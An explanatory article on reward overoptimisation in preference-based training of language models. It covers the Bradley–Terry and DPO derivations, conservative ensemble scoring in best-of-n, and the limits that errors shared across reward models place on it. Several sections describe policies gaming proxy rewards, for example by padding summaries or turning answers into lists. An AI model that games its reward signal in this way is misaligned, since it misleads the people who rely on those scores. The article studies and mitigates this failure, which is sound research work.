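# Conservative reward scoring in best-of-n sampling and direct preference optimisation

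## What is reward overoptimisation, and what does conservative scoring mean?

Developers commonly use human preferences in the last stage of training a language model. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the developers then steer the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model is an approximation learned from limited data, so optimising hard against it tends to produce answers that score well without being good. Reward overoptimisation is the stage at which further optimisation still raises the learned score while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

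Conservative scoring is a family of remedies for reward overoptimisation in which the optimiser uses a low but plausible estimate of a response's reward instead of the best guess. The principle behind it, pessimism, is older than its use on language models. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) call it the predominant approach in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its guesses about anything the data leave out.

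### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To turn such verdicts into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

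$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88% of the time.

The reward model itself is typically a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Training adjusts it until the observed verdicts are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

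$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the data determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, $C(x)$. This is harmless for a single reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two rewards which differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and, under the training objective described below, the same optimal language model. The constant causes problems when there are several reward models.

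### Three ways to use preferences

We can treat a language model as a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Optimisation starts from a fixed reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the optimised policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the network's weights. For each prompt, it draws $n$ responses from a fixed policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. The policy could have produced any of these responses by itself, so the distribution of outputs moves only modestly. Its KL divergence from the policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 nats for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

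Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for online reinforcement learning from preferences, does change the weights. The current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy a small step towards the responses that scored well. Then the cycle repeats with fresh responses from the changed policy. To keep the policy near its starting point, developers usually subtract a KL penalty, so that PPO aims to maximise

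$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without using a separate reward model or generating responses during training. This is possible because the objective has an exact solution, from which Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss.

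First, they find the best policy for a given reward. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective for one prompt can be rewritten as $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy reweighted exponentially in favour of high reward. This formula is of little practical use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

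The second step solves the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Third, they substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, for the same reason that the constant $C(x)$ made no difference earlier. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and what remains of the reward is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The resulting loss has nothing in it but two policies and the labelled pairs:

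$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the reward, so $\hat r_\theta$ is called the implicit reward. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

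### How a score can rise while answers get worse

Overoptimisation is hard to measure with human judges because plotting a curve would take many judgements of the policy's answers at every stage of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and measured the gold reward along the way. With both methods, the gold reward first rose and later fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, though the shape of the curve depended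 on the method.

Most experiments on conservative scoring use this proxy-and-gold design, at sizes that have grown over time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labels can miss what people want, and that this design can't measure that error because it treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition. They also warn that reward models may be more similar to one another than to a person.

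Part of the problem is statistical. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. This is because picking the highest estimate favours options with large positive errors as well as options that are good. In the paper's example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates are independent with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error.

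With more candidates the error grows. The expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws lies close to, and never above, $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n. The ceiling is 2.4 standard deviations for 16 draws and 3.7 for 1,000. When the options do differ in true value, only part of the winner's lead is illusory. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the average overstatement for the best-measured of $n$ candidates as

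$$(1-h^2)\, s\, \kappa_n$$

where $s$ is the spread of the measured values, $\kappa_n$ the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, and $h^2$ the fraction of a measured lead that is real (the formula assumes that the measurements used for the choice carry no error common to all candidates). Setting $h^2$ to zero, $s$ to one and $n$ to three gives back the 0.85.

Noise of this sort explains why the gold reward falls short of the proxy. It does not explain why the gold reward declines. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A response whose proxy score lies a distance $d$ above average then has an expected gold reward that lies above average by

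$$d \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, so more optimisation would always help. But the measured gold reward eventually fell, so either the noise is distributed in a more harmful way or something besides noise is at work. The researchers mainly attribute the fall to optimisation producing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it well past the point where longer answers stop being better.

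Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. When Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, the best gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. A plain logarithm fits the results for their smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. A defence that gets more out of a given set of comparisons could therefore still be useful.

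### Scoring by agreement

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all learn the same task. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train five on identical data. The five differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The hope is that the members agree where the data settle the matter and scatter where they do not. Write $R_1, \dots, R_k$ for the members' scores of one response. Coste and colleagues compare three ways of combining them:

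$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i$$

$$R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

Taking the minimum is called worst-case aggregation. The last formula subtracts an uncertainty penalty, here the variance of the members' scores, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly disagreement lowers the score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the standard deviation, which has the advantage of being in the same units as the reward.

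To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose response A has a gold reward of 1.0, response B has a gold reward of 0.5, and one of five reward models scores B far too high.

| | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Response B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Best-of-n with the mean returns B, the worse response. With either of the conservative scores it returns A.

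If at least one member of the ensemble does not overestimate a response, the minimum score cannot exceed the gold reward, because it is never higher than that member's score. The member can differ from response to response. The mean has no comparable guarantee. In an ensemble of five, a fifth of each member's error enters the mean, so an optimiser that finds a large enough error in one member can push the mean above the gold reward even when the other four are accurate. Averaging reduces independent noise, which makes the winner's curse milder, but Coste and colleagues are right not to count it as a conservative method.

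They add that, under the same condition, optimising the minimum will not result in overoptimisation. This is a little stronger than the inequality allows. The inequality guarantees only that the gold reward of the chosen response is at least as high as its score, which rules out the worse case of a high score on a bad response. The score can still rise while the gold reward falls. For example, a response with a gold reward of 3 and a minimum of 1 loses to one with a gold reward of 2 and a minimum of 1.5. If all members overrate the response, the guarantee fails, and the variance between their scores may be small as well.

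Conservative scoring also has drawbacks. Taking the minimum score discards a good response if even one ensemble member scores it too low, and there is no way to adjust how strict this is. The variance penalty can be adjusted through its weight, but that weight is one more setting to choose.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum and median across reward models are meaningless if each model has its own constant $C(x)$ for a prompt. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points below the others', taking the minimum is the same as using that model alone. The mean still ranks the responses correctly, because the constants add up to the same amount for each response. Differing constants also distort the variance. To fix this, *Helping or Herding?* adds a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero, so that all the models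 share roughly the same zero point.

### Why DPO is the hard case

Best-of-n and PPO both use a reward model to score responses, so one can replace its score with the minimum or penalised mean of several scores and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Plain DPO has no such score to lower, because its loss uses only the probabilities of the responses in the dataset and the preference labels on them. No reward model scores new responses during training. DPO's implicit reward is no substitute, because it is the policy itself expressed as a reward. It changes with every training step, and penalising it means penalising the policy's probabilities.

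DPO can overoptimise even though it doesn't use an explicit reward score. Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether a slight dip late in one of their own training runs was an example. A year later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported consistent overoptimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Fisch and colleagues note that remedies such as reward ensembles are simple to apply online but much less straightforward offline. Making DPO more conservative requires changing either the training pairs or the loss.

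## How does a conservative ensemble score change best-of-n selection?

Conservative best-of-n sampling ranks the $n$ responses by a combined score from $k$ reward models instead of a single model's score. The scoring formula doesn't change the candidates, so a conservative score helps only if the policy has produced a better response than the one it rules out. The extra computation is in the scoring, since an ensemble of five needs five scores per response instead of one.

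### Choosing between two responses

Suppose three reward models score two responses. Response A gets 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, and response B gets 5.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The mean scores are 2.0 for A and 2.4 for B, so best-of-n with the mean returns B, entirely because one model gave it 5.0. Worst-case aggregation uses the minimum scores, 1.9 and 1.0, so it returns A.

The variance penalty also leads to A. B's scores lie 2.6 above, 1.2 below and 1.4 below their mean, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ its variance and penalised score are

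$$\frac{2.6^2 + 1.2^2 + 1.4^2}{3} \approx 3.39, \qquad 2.4 - 0.5 \times 3.39 \approx 0.71$$

A's scores differ so little that its penalised score is still 2.00 after rounding. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.12 would put A first.

A may still not be the better response. If the first model's high score for B reflects a real merit that the other two models' scores do not capture, conservative scoring rejects the better response. The method assumes that, among thousands of candidates, a high score from only one model, like B's, is more often an error than a sign of real merit.

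B's penalised score of 0.71 is lower than any of the three scores it received. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, object that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. They derive a formula in which an imagined adversary shifts weight towards the lower scores and pays a price $\tau$ for departing from equal weights:

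$$R_{\text{soft}} = -\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-R_i/\tau}\Big)$$

This score approaches the mean when $\tau$ is very large and the minimum as $\tau$ approaches zero. If the ensemble's scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus $1/(2\tau)$ times the variance, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$. With $\tau = 1$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, response B gets 1.49 and A still wins with 2.00. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ equal to the KL coefficient of the training objective, but best-of-n has no such coefficient, so the developer must choose a value.

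Under the variance penalty, a response can also lose because one model gave it a higher score, which can't happen with the minimum. If the first model had given B 1.2 instead of 5.0, B's penalised score would have risen from 0.71 to 1.13. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. For normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues put the estimate's relative error at about 71% with five models. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

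### Putting the reward models on a common scale

The example assumes that a score of 2.0 means the same thing from every model. This may not hold, because each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt.

Suppose the third model's scores for this prompt are all 10 points lower, and there is also a response C that the first two models score poorly.

| | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
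|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common scale** | | | | |
| Response A | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| Response B | 5.0, 1.2, 1.0 | 2.40 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Response C | 0.5, 0.4, 2.5 | 1.13 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| **Third model 10 points lower** | | | | |
| Response A | 2.0, 1.9, −7.9 | −1.33 | −7.9 | −12.11 |
| Response B | 5.0, 1.2, −9.0 | −0.93 | −9.0 | −18.40 |
| Response C | 0.5, 0.4, −7.5 | −2.20 | −7.5 | −9.22 |

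On the common scale, C ranks last under all three formulas. After the shift, both conservative formulas select C. The minimum now depends only on the third model's score. The variance penalty does even worse because most of the variance now comes from the gap between the third model and the other two. The penalty therefore favours responses that narrow this gap, and a higher score from either of the first two models counts against a response.

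Eisenstein and colleagues' extra loss term deals with the problem during training, while others rescale the scores afterwards. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) subtract a constant from each model's scores and divide by another, using separate calibration data to set both. They warn that this does not automatically remove offsets specific to a prompt, because a model can be 10 points too low on one prompt and 10 too high on the next and still have the right average. To compare reward models, *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 over a whole dataset, which has the same limitation.

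*DARC* (2026) normalises within the prompt instead. For each scorer, it subtracts the mean of that scorer's values across the candidates and divides by their standard deviation. All the candidates must be present before any of them gets a final score, as they are in best-of-n. With this normalisation, both conservative formulas return A again on the shifted scores in the table. One drawback is that when a scorer rates all the candidates almost alike, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies its tiny differences until they count as much as another scorer's large ones.

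Coste and colleagues, who ran the original experiment on conservative best-of-n, do not describe such a step. They trained their five models from the same pretrained network on the same data, which may have kept the offsets small.

### The founding experiment

Coste and colleagues took their policy and proxy reward models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and each of the five proxies in the main ensemble had 44 million. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences. AlpacaFarm is a toolkit for simulating human feedback.

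The policy first learned from 10,000 demonstrations and then wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. The researchers used the gold model's scores to label one response in each pair as preferred. They also made a second version of the dataset with 25% of these labels reversed, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The reward models they trained on these data agreed with 60–75% of held-out labels.

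For the test, the policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A best-of-12,500 policy has a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the policy it samples from. Generating and scoring the responses took roughly 700 hours of computing on A100 GPUs.

Drawing fresh responses for every value of $n$ would have cost far more. Coste and colleagues instead used a method from *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web. For each prompt, one draws a single pool of $N$ responses and averages the result of best-of-n over every possible subset of size $n$. There is no need to go through the subsets one by one. Sort the pool from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let $g_i$ be the gold reward of the response in position $i$. That response wins in a subset exactly when the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. Its weight $w_i$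 is the share of subsets in which this happens, and the estimate adds up the weighted gold rewards:

$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}, \qquad \hat R_n = w_n\, g_n + w_{n+1}\, g_{n+1} + \dots + w_N\, g_N$$

In an example pool of four responses, the gold rewards are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.4, in order of rising proxy score. For $n = 1$, the estimated gold reward is the plain average, 0.55. For $n = 2$, there are six pairs. The response with the highest proxy score is selected from three of them, the next from two and the third from one, so the estimate rises to $(3 \times 0.4 + 2 \times 1.0 + 0.6)/6 \approx 0.63$. It then falls to 0.55 for $n = 3$ and 0.40 for $n = 4$.

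The estimate is unbiased because every subset of $n$ responses from the pool is itself a random sample from the policy. Comparing the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean only requires sorting the same pool by each score. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) later applied the method to pools of 64 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, and *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applied it to image generation.

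The curve is less reliable at its far end, where overoptimisation is most likely to appear, because when $n$ equals $N$ only one subset remains and each prompt contributes a single response. Neighbouring points also share most of their responses, so the curve looks smoother than one built from separate experiments would.

Shah and Li (2026) warn in *Holdout Best-of-N* that the winner's curse can inflate the measured reward if the same scores both select the winner and evaluate it. Coste and colleagues avoid this because the gold model takes no part in the selection. Shah and Li also point out that responses with tied scores must share their weights equally, because otherwise the result depends on the order in which the responses are stored.

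### What the ensembles gained

With correct labels, all three ensemble scores reached a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average for the five reward models used individually. With 25% of labels reversed, the gain was up to about 75% (the paper's abstract gives "up to 70%"). The mean, which is not a conservative score, also produced these gains, so much of the benefit came from using several models rather than from scoring conservatively.

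With noisy labels, best-of-n still overoptimised when it used the ensemble's mean score, but Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation up to 12,500 candidates when it used the minimum or the penalised mean. With PPO, these two scores prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty. The experiment with correct labels is a weaker test, because the researchers had difficulty observing overoptimisation in best-of-n without label noise.

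Percentage gains in reward are hard to interpret because they depend on the zero point of the gold scale, which is arbitrary when the scale is learned from preference data. The paper also reports win rates, meaning how often the ensemble's choice gets a higher gold score than a single model's choice for the same prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, the win rates were 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the penalised mean, each with a standard deviation of about one percentage point across the five single models. The two conservative scores were therefore barely better than the mean. The penalised mean had a larger lead over the mean with 7-million-parameter reward models (61.3% against 57.7%) and with 1.3-billion-parameter models (73.8% against 72.3%).

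Validation loss, the usual check, would not have shown a developer which single reward model to keep here to avoid running the whole ensemble. Among the five models trained on correct labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

Going from three ensemble members to four brought a noticeable improvement, but a fifth usually added little. The gains levelled off more sharply than they would with independent errors. In Afrin and Shihab's analysis, when the errors of the $k$ members are independent, the bound on how far the mean overstates the quality of the chosen response shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, apart from a constant for the prompt. Excluding that constant, the bound falls by 13% from three members to four and by 11% from four to five. The small gain from the fifth member could mean that the members share errors, or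 it could be noise in one experiment.

The researchers used a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, which performed best, though most reasonable values worked well. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold reward, and ensembles raised it further, even with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, almost the size of the policy. Ensembles also kept their advantage when the researchers reversed 35% of the labels.

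The paper's sample answers show that selecting with a conservative score can still return an answer with a factual error. For a question about the airport closest to Seattle, best-of-12,500 with a single reward model returned an answer that named the right airport but then mentioned a direct flight from San Francisco. Using the ensemble's minimum score led to a more relevant answer, but it gave the airport's code as SITE instead of SEA.

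It is uncertain how far these results carry over to practice. The policy and all the proxies are small and belong to one family, and the gold reward is another network's output. The label noise is also artificial. Reversing a fixed share of labels imitates how often people disagree, but people can also share a bias, such as favouring longer answers, which every ensemble member would learn. Coste and colleagues call for replications with other datasets and larger language models.

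### Human preferences and larger models

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensemble scoring with human preference data. Their reward models had up to 3 billion parameters, and a larger reward model from the same family judged the results. The table gives win rates for best-of-n with the 3-billion-parameter models against the policy without best-of-n. As in Coste and colleagues' design, the five ensemble members differ only in their fine-tuning random seed.

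| Score used for selection | Summaries of Reddit posts, $n = 64$ | Helpful dialogue, $n = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean − standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |

The ensembles beat the single model in every row, but the conservative scores do no better than the mean, and on dialogue they lose most of the mean's advantage over the single model. They were slightly better than the mean only with the smaller reward models on the summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem there, which would fit the results with Coste and colleagues' even smaller proxies. The amount of search also differs. Choosing among 64 responses amounts to about 3.2 nats, far short of 8.4, so there may be little overoptimisation for a conservative score to prevent.

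In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter policy and three reward models built on the same network. They chose among 50, 100 or 200 responses and had GPT-4 compare the chosen responses with answers from an older model. Over ten repetitions, the ensembles had consistently higher win rates than a single reward model. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean score made no significant difference compared with using the mean alone.

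The members of an ensemble can share most of their weights. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-n runs, one shared network with a small set of extra weights for each member performed as well as three full reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten output layers on a single network of about 2 billion parameters, which cuts storage from roughly 90 gigabytes to 9.

For someone who samples a few dozen or a few hundred responses, these results support averaging the scores of several reward models and give little reason to use their minimum score instead. The evidence for conservative scoring in best-of-n comes mainly from Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels and thousands of candidates.

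More recent experiments with conservative ensembles do not show whether that case holds for larger models, because they use the scores to train a policy rather than to select responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares its own method with five-member ensembles under all three formulas. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses three-member ensembles and policies of up to 3 billion parameters. It describes Coste and colleagues' penalty as proportional to the standard deviation, although their formula subtracts the variance. For response B in the example above, the standard deviation is 1.84 and the variance is 3.39, so a penalty weight tuned for one formula cannot be reused unchanged in the other.

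## What happens when every reward model in the ensemble makes the same mistake?

An ensemble catches an error only if at least one member doesn't make it. For example, we can add a bad response D to responses A and B on the common scale. D has a gold reward of 0.5, but all three reward models score it near 3.

| | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
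| Response B | 5.0, 1.2, 1.0 | 2.40 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Response D | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

All three formulas select D. Every model scores D exactly one point above A, so none of the formulas can rank A higher. A heavier variance penalty would not help, because the scores of A and D have the same variance.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

Reward models that start from the same pretrained network share more than their preference data. To test how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The versions of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. An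 ensemble of five could therefore combine one model from each pretraining run or five models from the same run.

Two of the tasks were the Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue described earlier. The third was to summarise news articles without contradicting them. The reward models for that task learned from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another, rather than from preference pairs.

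The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they often gave their highest scores to different summaries. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on summary preferences averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. When scoring the same 16 summaries per prompt, two models from the same pretraining run had the same top choice for 57% of prompts, and two models from different runs for only 40%.

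Models from the same pretraining run also tended to share overestimates. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Scores from other models of the same run rose 89% as much, but scores from models of different runs rose only 76% as much. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore misses some of the error that different pretraining would expose.

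Best-of-n did better under every scoring formula when the reward models in the ensemble differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning seed. The table gives win rates for the 3-billion-parameter ensembles and the gains in percentage points.

| Score used for selection | Reddit summaries, $n = 64$ | Helpful dialogue, $n = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% (+2.7) | 81.6% (+1.1) |
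| Mean − standard deviation | 89.5% (+2.3) | 79.7% (+0.9) |
| Median | 88.9% (+2.2) | 79.8% (+0.8) |
| Minimum | 88.3% (+1.5) | 79.2% (+0.4) |

Using more diverse ensemble members improved the mean the most and the minimum the least. One might have expected conservative scores to gain the most, since disagreement among diverse members carries more information. On dialogue, the choice of formula mattered at least as much as the kind of ensemble. The mean of five models from a single run scored 80.5%, higher than any other formula applied to models from different runs.

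The evaluator behind these win rates had learned from the same data as the ensembles, so the researchers also had a separate language model, PaLM 2, judge the results. For summaries, PaLM 2 confirmed the advantage of ensembles whose members had different pretraining, but it found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on dialogue. Single reward models were significantly worse on both tasks.

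Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did and produced visible overoptimisation. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for Reddit summaries after PPO. The first number in each cell comes from training with a KL penalty weight of 0.03, and the second from a weight of 0.01, which lets the policy optimise harder.

| Size of reward models | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | Different pretraining seeds, mean |
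|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With 770-million-parameter reward models, only the ensemble with different pretraining still gained from the extra optimisation. With the smallest models, every method got worse. Subtracting the standard deviation did not prevent this, and the ensemble with different pretraining then fell from −0.25 to −0.96. At 3 billion parameters, both kinds of ensemble did about equally well. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimisation than these scores do, which suggests that the larger reward model made some of the same errors as the models it was used to evaluate.

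### Errors that every member learned

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' answers had drifted far from both the reference policy's answers and the preference data. They found five, using 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining and the mean score:

- In helpful dialogue, about half of the answers became lists. In the preference data, the share was about 8% among preferred and rejected answers alike.
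- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. The preference data favoured both features only slightly.
- News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong.

Policies trained against the individual members drifted in the same ways. The evidence is a little weaker for lists, because only three of the five members raised the share of responses with lists to about half. A conservative score might have reduced the use of lists somewhat, but the researchers ran this analysis only with the mean. On the news task, ensembles brought little improvement, and the kind of ensemble hardly mattered. The researchers suspect that policies could easily get a high score from every reward model there by writing very short summaries.

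These findings go against the hope that ensemble members will disagree on inputs unlike their training data. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad, yet underestimate it far from the training data. For example, the members may all extrapolate a learned preference for length in the same way.

Pretraining is another source of shared error. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They had the models score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love", and Llama-based models favoured words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference appeared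 even between reward models trained by the same developer on the same preference data. The members of an ensemble built on one family would agree on that family's favoured words, and their agreement would reflect the base model as well as the human comparisons, though neither preference is an error in itself.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab turn the problem into a calculation. In the simplest version of their model, reward model $i$ gives a response the score

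$$R_i = q + c + u_i$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ an error common to all members and $u_i$ an error of that member alone. The three vary independently from response to response. The formula leaves out each prompt's constant, which does not affect the mean's choice.

Averaging the scores of $k$ models leaves $c$ as it was and reduces only the individual part:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{k}$$

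Disagreement has the opposite blind spot. The variance of the members' scores, which is what the variance penalty subtracts, has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{k-1}{k}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Model $i$ scores a response as $q + c + u_i$, where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is the error all the models share, and $u_i$ is the model's own error. The shared error doesn't affect the spread of the scores, because it moves every score and their mean by the same amount. Taking the minimum doesn't remove it either, since the minimum is $q + c + \min_i u_i$. A conservative formula can penalise a response for the models' individual errors, but the full shared error remains in the result.

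Suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.6 and the individual error a variance of 0.4. A single model's error then has a variance of 1. Averaging five models lowers it to 0.68, and no number of further models can take it below 0.6. The correlation between two members' errors, $\rho$, is 0.6 here, the shared fraction of the variance. More generally, if each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation is $\rho$,

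$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of models, $k_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent models whose mean would be as accurate as the ensemble's. With $\rho = 0.6$, $k_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.5 for five models and 1.6 for twenty. It cannot exceed $1/\rho$, or about 1.7.

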